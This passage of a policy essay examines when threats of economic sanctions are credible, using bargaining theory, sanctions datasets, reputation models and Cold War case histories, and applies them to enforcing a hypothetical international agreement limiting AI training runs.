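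Sunk costs separate determined senders from the rest. If one government values compliance at 12, another values it at 5, and preparing for an embargo costs 6, the first will pay if it expects the target to comply as a result, but the second won't. A target that sees the preparations can infer that it faces the first government. The money is gone whether or not the sender imposes sanctions, so the expense itself doesn't affect the sender's final choice.

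An audience cost changes that choice directly. If backing down would cost a leader an amount a, the condition for carrying out the threat becomes

$$R + a > c_S$$

A government with R = 4 and c<sub>S</sub> = 6 would normally be bluffing. But if its leader has publicly promised to impose sanctions and would lose more than 2 by breaking that promise, the government would rather impose them. If the target believes this and complies, the leader loses nothing. Tied hands therefore leave the leader better off than sunk costs when the threat works, but are more dangerous when it fails. They also depend on the target knowing that voters would punish the leader for backing down, and on voters caring about the issue. Few voters might care about a threat over chip exports unless the sanctions had already raised prices at home, and then they might punish the leader for refusing to back down.

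Some preparations against an AI producer could both show a country's resolve and reduce the harm it would suffer. A country that builds up a large stock of gallium before threatening China shows that it is serious by spending the money early. The stock also lowers c<sub>S</sub>, because the country would suffer less if China cut off supplies. The United States' allies could prepare similarly by paying for alternatives to American cloud services, but a government might want these anyway, in which case the target would learn less about its resolve.

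If a threat shows resolve by hurting the sender, one that hurts the sender very little may not show enough resolve. *Credibility is Not Enough*, Pfundstein's 2014 dissertation on American military threats, argues that these threats became less effective after the Cold War because drones, contractors and borrowed money had so reduced the burden of using force. Weak states believed that the United States would attack, but not that it would keep fighting until it won.

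The evidence for this is thin. Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* reviews the book that followed, Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats*, which reports that American threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards, based on only 19 cases. Sechser thinks three of the Cold War successes were not really successes, and without them the Cold War rate falls to 27 percent. He also asks why a target would doubt a country's staying power if fighting is such a small burden for that country. Before the 2011 war in Libya, President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops. Muammar Qaddafi had good reason to expect air strikes and to think the United States would go no further.

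Sechser's reading fits the two conditions better. A low c<sub>S</sub> makes a limited measure credible, but it doesn't show the target whether the sender would accept a larger cost later. The same problem can arise with economic pressure. *Why Economic Sanctions Rarely Signal Resolve*, a statistical study based on a signaling model, found that sanctions are usually so cheap that a target can't use them to tell a determined sender from a bluffing one. An embargo on a central AI producer would be an exception because it would be expensive enough to show resolve, but only after both sides had begun to bear the costs.

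### Taking the decision out of the sender's hands

A government can also try to make its sanctions automatic by announcing in advance which violation will trigger them and requiring officials to apply them. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on nuclear threats underlies much of this theory, advised leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". He also wrote about brinkmanship, a more dramatic approach in which a state raises a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

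Eaton and Engers's example is the Jackson Amendment, an American law that linked a country's trade status to its citizens' freedom to emigrate. A legislature returns to a subject only occasionally, but it can instruct officials to lift sanctions as soon as the target complies. A law like this can therefore support both the threat of sanctions and the assurance that compliance will end them.

Drezner objected that presidents usually find a way around such laws. How much this matters depends on the value of the violation. If a target would gain 4 from a violation and lose 10 under sanctions, it will comply even if it expects the president to waive them half the time, because its expected loss is still 5. If the violation is worth 8, it will comply only if it expects waivers less than a fifth of the time. A law with generous waivers may therefore deter minor violations of an AI agreement but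 not the most valuable training runs.

A sender that ties its hands risks losses it could otherwise avoid. Suppose compliance is worth 12 to the sender, while imposing sanctions would cost it 8 and bring a benefit of only 2. Without a law requiring sanctions, the sender would back down if defied, and the target would know this. With a law that allows no waivers, the sender gains 12 whenever a target complies and loses 6 whenever one defies it. It gains on average as long as fewer than two-thirds of targets defy it, but when one does, the sender must impose sanctions it would rather drop.

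If inspectors wrongly concluded that a country had exceeded a training limit, the law would still impose sanctions. They would hurt everyone for nothing, and the country could not end them by stopping a violation it had never committed. Allowing time for an appeal would help, but it would also give a real violator time to finish training.

International agreements can make threats more credible in other ways. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes institutions that create commitments from those that serve as costly signals. An AI agreement could create a commitment by requiring automatic sanctions. It could also serve as a costly signal by requiring countries to stockpile chips and minerals before they join. They would spend money early but be freer to decide later whether to impose sanctions.

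Governments seem to prefer not to bind themselves. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states rarely tie their hands over war and would rather sink costs, which leaves them a way out. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let members stay out of a war without violating it. Reiter limits the argument to war, where a binding promise could end in nuclear destruction. A government can reverse sanctions, even if it can't recover all its losses, so it may be more willing to bind itself to them. But a break with a central AI producer would be among the most expensive sanctions it could impose. Its legislators would therefore have the strongest reason to include a waiver in that case, although a waiver would also weaken that threat the most.

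## What datasets of threatened and imposed sanctions show

Bargaining models predict that sanctions work mostly as threats. For years researchers could not test this properly because the dataset most of them used contained almost no threats.

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott built that dataset from prominent sanctions cases, beginning with the First World War. Their 1990 edition had 116 cases and produced the familiar success rate of 34 percent. The rate was only 24 percent for sanctions that began after 1973. Drezner found that only five of the 116 cases ended at the threat stage, and Hufbauer and his colleagues had scored four of those as complete successes. Elliott acknowledged to him by email that "there are many that we have missed".

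The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the same cases and accepted only about 5 percent as successes. He excluded trade disputes, and he did not count sanctions as successful where he thought military force had decided the outcome. The gap between 34 and 5 percent therefore comes mostly from a disagreement about what to count. Even if Pape is right about every case, we can learn little about threats from his figure, because the list he was correcting left most of them out.

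### 195 American disputes

A threat that works quietly may leave no public record, so Drezner studied disputes under American laws that require officials to make their threats openly. Under Section 301 of US trade law, the government can threaten countries that keep out American goods. Other laws let it threaten to withdraw tariff preferences from developing countries that violate labor standards, or to restrict trade with countries that break environmental rules. Each process has formal steps, so researchers can find the threats that succeeded as well as those that led to sanctions.

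Drezner combined three existing collections of sanctions disputes, most of them from the mid-1970s to the 1990s. He counted a success only if the target made a significant change and put it into practice.

| Type of dispute | Ended at threat stage | Success rate | Sanctions imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labor standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environment | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
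| All | 135 | 66.7% | 60 | 41.7% |

The United States won 115 of these disputes, 90 of them (78 percent) without having to impose sanctions. A study of only imposed sanctions would miss those 90 successes.

The two success rates are hard to compare because the 66.7 percent for threats excludes those that the target defied and the United States then carried out, even though those threats also failed. If all 60 imposed sanctions began as threats, then 90 of 195 threats worked, or 46 percent, which is only slightly better than the 41.7 percent for imposed sanctions. Drezner's data are good evidence that most successes happen before sanctions begin, but much weaker evidence that a threat is more likely to work than a sanction.

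In the environmental cases, many of the targets that gave in after the United States imposed sanctions did so within days, apparently because they had thought the threat was a bluff.

Pape and others object that trade and regulatory disputes differ from security disputes because the stakes are lower and nobody expects a war. Drezner replies that at least six statistical studies found no sign that military threats helped sanctions succeed, and that most of the demands in the Hufbauer data were also modest. He adds that higher stakes would lower the overall success rate of security sanctions, but successes should still come mainly at the threat stage. This is a reasonable defense of the pattern, but the percentages may not apply to higher-stakes disputes. A government that changes its fishing rules to keep its access to the American market might not stop a valuable AI training run to keep that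 access.

### 1,412 cases from around the world

The largest collection that includes threats is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes how researchers searched news archives and newspaper indexes for words such as "embargo" and "asset freeze" and summarized each possible case. Coders then used the summaries to record the demand, the costs and the outcome. The dataset contains 1,412 cases, with sanctions imposed in 845 and only threatened in 567. Nearly half of all the cases were purely trade disputes.

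News searches find public threats more easily than private ones, and threats by the United States more easily than those by most other countries. The United States was the main sender in 48 percent of the cases. Each target also counts as a separate case, so one campaign can produce many cases. The United States' campaign between 2000 and 2005 to press members of the International Criminal Court to exempt Americans from prosecution accounts for 71 cases, or 5 percent of the dataset.

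By design, TIES leaves out most successful deterrence. American law threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism or tests a nuclear weapon, but TIES does not count this as a threat against every country. A case begins only when a country breaks the rule or a government makes an explicit threat. A dataset like TIES would therefore have no record of a standing penalty in an AI agreement that deterred everyone.

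Morgan and colleagues use several definitions of success. Targets gave in fully or partly in 384 cases (27 percent). Adding negotiated settlements, in which the sender may have made concessions too, raises the total to 576 (41 percent). On this looser definition, senders succeeded in 262 of the 567 disputes that never went beyond a threat (46 percent) and in 314 of the 845 in which they imposed sanctions (37 percent).

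Threats again had a higher success rate than imposed sanctions, but the gap was much smaller than in Drezner's data. The claim that most successes are invisible does not hold in this dataset, because 55 percent of them came after sanctions began.

These rates count as failures 388 cases that were still going on or whose outcomes the coders could not determine. Morgan and colleagues don't report how many of the 388 belong to each stage, and the comparison depends heavily on this.

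| Treatment of the 388 unknown outcomes | Threat only | Imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of them as failures | 46% | 37% |
| Drop them, assuming equal shares of both groups | 64% | 51% |
| Drop them, assuming all were imposed sanctions | 46% | 69% |

If about 100 or fewer of the cases with unknown outcomes were threats, dropping all the unknown cases would make imposed sanctions look more successful. The number of threats could well be that low, because the coders closed a threat case after a year without news, whereas an embargo can stay in force for decades. The unfinished cases therefore probably include more sanctions than threats. But an embargo that has lasted decades without changing the target's policy has failed so far, and dropping it would overstate the success rate of imposed sanctions. Counting such cases as failures is more sensible, as is treating the nine-point lead for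 threats as uncertain.

### Following the same threats from start to finish

Morgan and Kobayashi avoid part of this problem by following 625 TIES threats through each stage. They use the strict definition, so a negotiated settlement does not count as a success.

The target gave in to 134 of the 625 threats, or 21 percent. The sender imposed sanctions in 285 of the other 491 cases, and the target then gave in in 93 of those, or 33 percent. Threats were less likely to work than sanctions, but they produced 59 percent of all the successes because senders make many more threats than they carry out.

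The encyclopedia entry *Sanction threats* (Morgan, 2025) summarizes the research as showing that threats often work even though imposed sanctions often fail. These figures support a narrower claim. Threats account for a large share of what sanctions achieve, so leaving them out understates how useful sanctions are. But about four out of five threats in this sample did not get the target to comply before sanctions began.

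When the target did not give in, the sender imposed sanctions 58 percent of the time. Some of the remaining cases ended in a negotiated settlement, so not all of them were bluffs. A target that knew nothing else about the sender might therefore start with a rough estimate of 0.6 for p, the probability that the sender will carry out its threat. By the condition p·c<sub>T</sub> > v, that would deter a violation worth up to about 60 percent of what the sanctions would cost the target. A target would have reason to start with a lower estimate if the sanctions would be unusually expensive for the sender, because most senders in the data threatened sanctions that would cost them little.

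### What the expected costs do

TIES coders used press reports and histories to rate the expected cost of each sanction to the sender and to the target as minor, major or severe, and Morgan and Kobayashi combined the last two categories. When the results of their simplest regression are converted into probabilities, a threat over a non-security issue has about a 23 percent chance of success if the expected cost to the sender was minor, and about an 8 percent chance if it was major or severe.

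This is some of the most direct evidence on whether a threat is harder to believe when carrying it out would hurt the sender, but it rests on few cases. Judging by the margin of error, only about 40 of the 625 threats were in the high-cost group, and perhaps three of those succeeded. When Morgan and Kobayashi controlled for trade, alliances, democracy and the clarity of the demand, the estimated effect was almost as large, but they could no longer rule out chance. The result still leans toward the view that high costs to the sender make a threat less credible. If threatening a costly sanction showed resolve, these threats should have succeeded more often than the others.

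The target's cost has a clearer effect. Among disputes that ended at the threat stage, each step up in that cost, from minor to major to severe, multiplied the odds of success by almost six. One step would raise a one-in-four chance of success to about two in three.

Senders were also more likely to carry out a failed threat when the sanctions would hurt the target more. On issues of less importance to the target, they acted on about 66 percent of failed threats when the target's expected cost was high, and 55 percent when it was low. The bargaining model that Morgan helped create predicts the opposite, because a target that refuses despite a high cost is probably too stubborn to move, so the sender should give up. Drezner's model, in which a rival's loss counts as a gain for the sender, fits these results better.

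Researchers have also used TIES to test whether threats work better when the target understands the sender's intentions, and when backing down would hurt the sender's leader politically (audience costs). Both are hard to measure directly, so the tests rely on proxies. One proxy for understanding is the number of alliance links separating two countries, which is one for direct allies and two for countries with a common ally. A proxy for audience costs is how democratic the sender is. Neither proxy predicted success among disputes that ended at the threat stage. Compared with imposed sanctions, however, threats did better between close allies and when the sender was more democratic.

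This modestly supports both ideas. The alliance result is also hard to interpret, because allies know more about each other's intentions and expect fewer disputes. Drezner would attribute their willingness to concede to the expectation of fewer disputes.

In Morgan and Kobayashi's regressions, threats that specified what the target had to change succeeded significantly more often than threats with vague demands. A numerical limit on computing power would have this advantage over a demand to develop AI "responsibly", provided that inspectors could measure it.

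### Whether senders threaten adversaries more

The evidence for the two parts of the sanctions paradox differs. Drezner's claim that senders are more willing to threaten adversaries has good support. Morgan and Kobayashi examined pairs of countries in every year from 1945 to 2005, almost 850,000 observations, and found that countries were more likely to threaten those with different alliances from their own or with which they had a military dispute.

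A list of targets obscures this pattern because Japan and South Korea, both American allies, rank second and third in TIES, ahead of China. Both trade heavily with the United States, and trade gives countries something to argue about and something they can threaten to restrict. Morgan and Kobayashi still find an effect of differing alliances after accounting for how much each pair of countries traded.

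### Whether allies concede more

Scholars agree less about the other part of the paradox. Drezner's regressions in *The Sanctions Paradox* supported his model, but they relied on the Hufbauer data. His model predicts that an ally will concede early and quietly, and the data lacked exactly these cases. Drezner later reported that the model could also explain Section 301 disputes, where the record of threats is much better.

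*Prior Political Relations Works*, a master's thesis by Benalcazar Jativa (2018), combined 60 estimates from 18 studies that included the warmth of earlier relations in their statistical models. Good relations made success significantly more likely in 68 percent of the estimates, and none showed a significant effect in the other direction. But small studies with large positive results were overrepresented, which suggests that researchers or journals had favored such results. Correcting for this reduced the weighted average effect by about four-fifths, from 0.675 to 0.139. Because the studies measured relations in different ways, the 0.139 does not translate into a simple change in the chance of success.

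The small effect that remains comes mostly from imposed sanctions. About three-quarters of the estimates were based on some edition of the Hufbauer data, and only a tenth on TIES.

Morgan and Kobayashi's results are less favorable to Drezner. They found no clear relationship between the similarity of two countries' alliances and the success of a threat. Imposed sanctions were less successful against countries whose alliances resembled the sender's. Selection could explain the second result more easily than the first, because an ally that has already refused a threat is likely to be unusually stubborn.

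One possible answer is that senders ask more of their allies. Drezner's model predicts the size of a concession, but these tests measure whether the target met the demand. If a government asks for a concession of size 7 from an ally and size 4 from an adversary, and each agrees half the time, the success rates are equal but the ally concedes more. TIES coders scored how much of its goals each side achieved, from 0 to 10, but Morgan and colleagues warn that different coders gave the same case quite different scores. The scores therefore cannot settle whether allies concede more.

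### Russia and its neighbors

Drezner's comparison of Russia's former Soviet neighbors avoids some of these problems because Russia made all the demands. He counted 39 times in the 1990s when Russia threatened or used economic pressure, and 59 percent of these attempts, or about 23, succeeded. Russia's allies conceded more than its other neighbors did.

The institute behind the Hufbauer dataset counted only cases in which Russia imposed sanctions. It recorded five over the same period, of which two (40 percent) succeeded. Russia was using economic pressure several times a year and usually succeeding, but someone relying on that list would have thought that it seldom did so and usually failed.

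These results come from a region where Russia had extraordinary leverage. Its neighbors had belonged to the same state a few years earlier, and their pipelines, factories and railways still connected them to Russia. Drezner also judged both the relationships and the concessions himself, although he covered all of Russia's neighbors, which left less room to pick convenient examples.

Hillebrand and Bervoets re-examined the same countries in the 2000s. Russia still used economic pressure extensively, but with much less success, and Drezner's model had become less accurate. They tentatively suggest that Russia's earlier victories had led its neighbors to find other trading partners and sources of energy. Russia might have served its long-term interests better by pressing them less hard in the 1990s.

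The loss of leverage fits Drezner's model, but the model's declining accuracy suggests that something else changed too. A country whose gas supply has been threatened may expect more conflict afterwards, which the model does not allow for. Under an AI agreement, a supplier of chips or minerals that used its position to win several minor disputes might find that its customers had other suppliers, or trusted it less, by the time a major violation occurred.

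### Newer data

TIES ends in 2005. Weber and Schneider (2022), in *Post-Cold War sanctioning by the EU, the UN, and the US*, introduced EUSANCT, a dataset of 326 threatened and imposed sanctions from 1989 to 2015. They found no growth over that period in either the use of sanctions or their overall success. The United States was the most active sender, but the European Union and the United Nations appeared to be more successful.

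EUSANCT covers only these three senders, so it has no cases of China threatening sanctions or of Taiwan or South Korea acting alone. The Global Sanctions Database, also recent, covers many more senders but records imposed sanctions rather than threats, so it has the problem that TIES was meant to solve.

### How few cases resemble a threat against a central AI producer

Major powers are often targets. The United States was the target in 103 TIES cases, more than any other country, and China in about 45. Together, these cases make up roughly a tenth of the dataset.

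Weaker countries also impose sanctions on stronger ones surprisingly often. Mertens's working paper *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* splits the TIES coalitions into their individual members, which gives 2,007 pairs of senders and targets. The sender had a smaller economy than the target in 494 of these pairs, and the target was the United States in 161 of those.

Cases in which the sender also expected to suffer badly are much rarer. Morgan and Kobayashi studied roughly 40 high-cost threats. If a tenth of those targeted the United States or China, there would be about four cases involving either country. The true number may be higher, because large economies are expensive to sanction, but it is probably still too small for a reliable statistical test. These cases also date from before 2006, when China's economy was far smaller than it is now.

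Some of the best-known sanctions against a major power cost the senders little. In 1973, Arab oil exporters cut production and threatened a total embargo to punish the United States and other countries that supported Israel. Mertens notes that the United States did not retaliate with sanctions. Oil was as hard to replace then as advanced chips are now, but its price almost quadrupled within months, so the exporters could sell less and still earn more. Taiwan could not count on earning more if it stopped selling chips to its largest customers.

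The threat of sanctions against Russia before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine is closer in its stakes, because the target was a major power and many European senders depended on Russian gas. The threat did not prevent the invasion (The New York Times, 2022).

Allies have successfully threatened the United States, though over much smaller issues. In 2015 the World Trade Organization authorized Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions over American country-of-origin labeling rules. The American economy was almost seven times the size of theirs combined. According to Mertens, US officials defended repealing the rules as a way to comply with the ruling and avoid the sanctions. Canada and Mexico had legal permission to act and a specific demand, which the United States could meet by giving up a labeling rule.

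## Whether carrying out one costly sanction makes the next threat believed

A government may impose sanctions at a net loss to itself to show other governments that it carries out its threats. Some of them may then give in to later threats before it has to impose sanctions. The penalty for backing down comes from these future targets, whereas an audience cost comes from a leader's own voters.

### A loss now for compliance later

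For the last sender in the section on theory, imposing the sanction would cost 8 and bring a benefit of 2, for a net loss of 6. If imposing it instead of backing down raised the chance of compliance by ten percentage points in every later dispute, and compliance were worth 10 each time, the sender would gain an average of 1 from each later dispute. It would then do better to impose the sanction if there were more than six later disputes, and to back down if there were fewer.

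A government that cares less about the distant future needs more later disputes to recover the 6. If it gives each dispute 10 percent less weight than the one before, eight are worth only 5.1 to it today, and it would need eleven.

### The chain-store problem

The ten points are an assumption, and there is a well-known argument that they should be zero. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) illustrates it with a chain store that has branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which would hurt the rival but also leave the chain worse off than sharing. It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

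But in the last town the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it will share the market. The last rival knows this and opens its shop. A price war in the second-last town can't change what happens in the last one, so the chain will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every rival therefore opens a shop, and the chain never fights. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still expect it to share.

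Selten called this a paradox because the logic is sound but people would probably not behave that way. If it held for sanctions, and everyone knew which dispute would be the last, a sender known to lose by imposing sanctions could never gain a reputation for imposing them.

### How a small doubt restores the threat

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having the chain's rivals think there is a small chance that it prefers a price war to sharing a market. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because fighting lets it pass for one that prefers price wars. Sharing even one market would reveal that it is ordinary.

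The same model applies to sanctions. Suppose a target gains 5 from each violation and loses 10 if sanctioned, so it complies if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above one half. A sender is tough if it would gain from imposing sanctions even in a single dispute. Only a tough sender would impose sanctions in the last dispute, so the last target complies only if it thinks the chance that the sender is tough is above one half.

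In the dispute before that, 25 percent is enough. If an ordinary sender imposes sanctions a third of the time, the total chance of sanctions is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A tough sender accounts for half of the total probability of sanctions, so if sanctions follow, the last target will raise its estimate that the sender is tough from 25 to 50 percent. With each additional dispute, the sender needs only half as high an initial chance of being tough.

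| Disputes left, including this one | Chance of a tough sender needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

When more than ten disputes remain, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sender is tough is enough to deter the target, and the sender rarely has to impose sanctions. But the sender must be patient, because if compliance is worth twice what sanctions cost, a sender that weighs the next dispute less than a third as heavily as the present one will back down the first time a target defies it. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it.

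Kreps and Wilson admit that small changes in what the players know can greatly change the result. One such change, important for major powers, is a rival that meets the chain repeatedly and has its own reputation to protect. Both sides may then keep fighting in the hope that the other will give in, even if they are almost certain to lose money in the meantime. A rival that meets the chain only once has little reason to hold out. The United States and China expect to face each other many times, so if one sanctioned the other over an AI agreement, each would have a reason to endure a long deadlock to protect its reputation for the next dispute.

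### When there may be no later dispute

The members of an AI agreement might think that a major violation is the only dispute that matters. If the prohibited training run produced a system that gave its owner a lasting advantage, or one that nobody could control, there might be no later violations to deter. The violator would then be like the last rival in the chain-store story, and sanctions would have to be worth their cost in that dispute alone. They might be worth it if the violation were dangerous enough.

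A reputation earned through earlier sanctions would also help less than the members might hope. A government that once imposed sanctions to make later targets believe its threats would no longer have that motive, and the violator could work this out.

In reality, nobody would know which dispute was the last. The sender in the worked example needs an average of six later disputes to break even. If each dispute has a fixed chance of being followed by another, that chance must be at least six in seven. Members who thought each major violation had a one-in-five chance of being the last would expect only four more, too few to justify sanctions for the sake of reputation.

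The members could show more often that they enforce their rules by also penalizing minor breaches, such as a refused inspection or a shipment of unreported chips. But these penalties would cost the members too little to prove much about whether they would impose a costly sanction.

### What happened after the United States backed down

Peterson (2013), in *Sending a Message*, tested whether targets' responses to American sanction threats from 1971 to 2000 depended on what the United States had recently done to other countries that resisted. He found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down, and somewhat weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions.

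Kleinberg (2008), in *Reputations in Economic Coercion*, estimated a similar effect in 275 cases from the TIES data, counting negotiated settlements as successes. Each sender's record was the share of defied threats it had carried out, which averaged 69 percent. Raising that share by one standard deviation, to 86 percent, raised the predicted chance that a threat would succeed from 29 to 38 percent. Raising the sender's dependence on trade with the target by one standard deviation lowered the predicted chance from 29 to 22 percent. A good record might therefore offset some of the doubt that a high cost creates.

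These figures suggest that the ten points in the worked example are too many for a single sanction. A sender that has carried out seven of ten defied threats will have a record of 73 percent if it carries out the next one and 64 percent if it backs down. By Kleinberg's estimate, that difference is worth between four and five points of compliance, so the sender would need 13 or 14 later disputes to recover its 6. After a hundred defied threats, one more decision would be worth about half a point, and the sender would need more than 120 disputes. A famous sanction against a major power might count for more than an ordinary one, and Peterson's results suggest that recent behavior matters, but an experienced sender probably can't change its reputation much with one act.

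Kleinberg also found that a sender's record against the same target made no significant difference, which is surprising because a government should know its own history with the sender better than it knows other governments' histories. Kleinberg suggests that most targets may have had too few disputes with any one sender to learn much from them.

The results of both studies have another possible explanation. An administration that is reluctant to disrupt trade will back down from one threat and may look just as reluctant when it makes the next. The second target could infer this reluctance from the administration's current priorities without knowing anything about the first dispute.

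Countries that the sender has not threatened may pay less attention to its sanctions. *What Economic Sanctions Signal* (Venteicher 2009) examined states that shared either a region or a record of human rights abuse with a country under American sanctions. It found no direct evidence that the sanctions changed these states' relations with the United States, although Venteicher thinks the study's measures may have been too crude to detect a change.

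### Whether governments look at the record

Several political scientists doubt that governments judge threats by past behavior at all. Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and the Cold War and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American officials predicted an opponent's actions from whether it had backed down before. They looked at the opponent's power and its interests in the current dispute. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important regions.

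Jonathan Mercer argues from psychology that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute this to its circumstances, but when it stands firm, they attribute this to its character. If so, carrying out a threat should improve a sender's reputation with its adversaries, and backing down should do that reputation little harm. Peterson's results suggest the opposite.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that the critics looked in the wrong place for the influence of past behavior, which is one of the main ways to learn what a government's interests are. Once officials have decided that an opponent doesn't care much about an issue, they may never again mention the events that convinced them. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned that Britain had preferred to make deals over its colonial interests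 since the Suez crisis of 1956, and had recently abandoned its settlers in Rhodesia. What Argentine officials said after the invasion shows no sign of this reasoning.

In a study of military disputes from 1816 to 2001, a country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. The increase was still about 60 percent when the study left out the opponent the country had yielded to, so bystanders were learning from it too. The effect was much stronger when the new challenge was over the same issue. Countries that had yielded over territory were more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over something else had a far smaller effect that might have been due to chance.

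Pfundstein Chamberlain objects in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), an article in War on the Rocks, that this test measures who won earlier disputes, not what anyone believed about the winner. A country that keeps winning may simply be strong. The article adds that the United States carried out every threat it made to compel another state in a crisis between 1945 and 2007, yet most of the threats it made after the Cold War failed. Saddam Hussein expected an American attack in 2003 and still refused to comply.

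Never backing down is clearly not enough to make targets comply. But a country that has never backed down provides no evidence of how doing so would affect its later threats. Peterson's study includes cases of backing down and concerns sanctions, so it is better evidence here.

### What a cheap sanction tells a major power

In the chain-store models, a price war costs the same in every town, but sanctioning a small economy costs much less than sanctioning a central AI producer. An earlier example shows how much this difference matters. In that example, the target thought that R, the sender's benefit from acting, was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If R is the same in every dispute, the target can learn about it from the sender's past actions.

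| What the sender did earlier | Possible values of R | Chance it will now impose a sanction costing it 8 | Response if the violation is worth 4 and sanctions cost the target 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 10 | 20% | Defies |
| Imposed a sanction costing it 2 | 2 to 10 | 25% | Defies |
| Imposed a sanction costing it 6 | 6 to 10 | 50% | Complies |
| Backed down from a sanction costing it 2 | 0 to 2 | 0% | Defies |

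Carrying out the cheap sanction adds only five points to the next threat's credibility, while backing down destroys it. The pattern is similar if the next sanction is also cheap, with a cost to the sender of 2. Having imposed a sanction before then raises the threat's credibility from 80 to 100 percent, while having backed down lowers it to zero. Since most sanctions are cheap for the sender, this could explain why Peterson found clearer evidence that backing down hurts than that acting helps.

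Failing to act against a major power does less damage to a sender's credibility elsewhere. A sender that backs down from a sanction costing it 8 shows only that R is below 8. A small state facing a sanction that would cost the sender 2 would still put the chance of it at 75 percent. A coalition that was unwilling to sanction the United States or China might therefore keep most of its credibility against smaller violators.

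The table probably overstates what a major power would learn, because R varies between disputes. A government may care a lot about one violator and little about another, or enforce the same rule unevenly, as the United States did with buyers of Russia's S-400 missiles. The Soviet leaders Hopf studied seem to have reasoned this way when they ignored what the United States did in places it cared less about.

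Failed sanctions can also hurt a reputation. In *The US is more likely to impose sanctions on countries that have poor allies* (London School of Economics), Peksen and Peterson found that the United States became less likely to sanction a country as that country's allies grew richer. They think it hesitates when sanctions might show that it can't punish defiance. If a coalition sanctioned a central AI producer and the producer continued its training run, the next violator would know that the coalition was willing to act, but also that a country could survive the sanctions.

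## Case histories: US economic pressure on the Soviet Union and China, 1980 to 1994

In three famous disputes between 1980 and 1994, the United States used trade to pressure a communist major power and gave up before the other side had met its main demand. It cut grain sales to the Soviet Union over the invasion of Afghanistan, withheld equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline in response to martial law in Poland, and threatened to restrict China's access to the American market over human rights. The costs on the American side fell on different people each time, which helps show when those costs matter.

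### The grain embargo, 1980–81

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan on December 27, 1979. On January 4, 1980, President Carter suspended all grain shipments beyond the 8 million tons a year promised in a trade agreement, according to the agricultural economist Cochrane. The United States wanted the troops withdrawn, but the embargo took effect immediately, without a prior threat, so the Soviet Union had no chance to avoid it by complying.

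The embargo was well timed because the Soviet harvest had been disastrous. American officials had offered Moscow 25 million tons of grain that October, and the embargo withdrew 17 million tons, which Moscow needed mainly to feed livestock. But the CIA's *USSR* (1981), a secret assessment, estimated that Moscow replaced about half of the withdrawn grain within the year. The United States had asked the other big exporters not to fill the gap. Argentina refused and sold 6 million tons, twice what the CIA had expected before the embargo. Canada, Australia and the European Community promised to keep to "traditional" levels, which in practice meant selling about as much as they ever had, or more. Washington then signed a grain agreement with China, which Canada and Australia thought broke an American promise not to take their usual customers during the embargo.

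Soviet grain imports came to about 28 million tons instead of the expected 36 million. The missing grain could have produced 650,000 tons of pork, or 4 percent of the country's meat output. Moscow drew on its reserves to cover part of the shortfall, and meat production fell by 3 percent. The CIA expected imports to rise by 6 million tons the next year even if the embargo continued, and thought that crowded Soviet ports would be a bigger obstacle than unwilling sellers. Argentina's harbors were too shallow for the largest ships, so carrying the same amount of grain took about twice as many ships.

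On the day he announced the embargo, Carter ordered the Department of Agriculture to protect farmers. The department took over exporters' Soviet contracts and bought corn and wheat from farmers. GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting the Impact of the Soviet Grain Sales Suspension*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that the way the department handled these purchases increased the cost to taxpayers. Agri-Pulse, a farm news service, puts total compensation at about $2.2 billion. Grain prices fell at first, but the economist Alex McCalla told Agri-Pulse that higher price supports probably left farmers better off in the medium term.

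Farmers hated the embargo anyway. They may have been reacting to more than one policy, since farmdoc daily (2018) lists four American embargoes or moratoria on farm exports in seven years and suggests that together they had a greater effect than any one alone. Ronald Reagan promised during the 1980 campaign to end the grain embargo, and he lifted it in April 1981 with the Soviet army still in Afghanistan, where it stayed until 1989.

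The beginning of the embargo fits Drezner's model well. Washington accepted losses to hurt an adversary, and Moscow unsurprisingly refused to give up a war over a 3 percent fall in meat production. The ending is harder to explain with the model. Reagan was more hostile to the Soviet Union than Carter was, and under the model a more hostile sender should be more willing to prolong a deadlock. Argentina's grain sales did reduce the damage to Moscow, which gave Washington less reason to continue. But Reagan promised to end the embargo while it was having its greatest effect, and farmers' votes explain that better than anything in the model.

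### The Siberian pipeline, 1981–82

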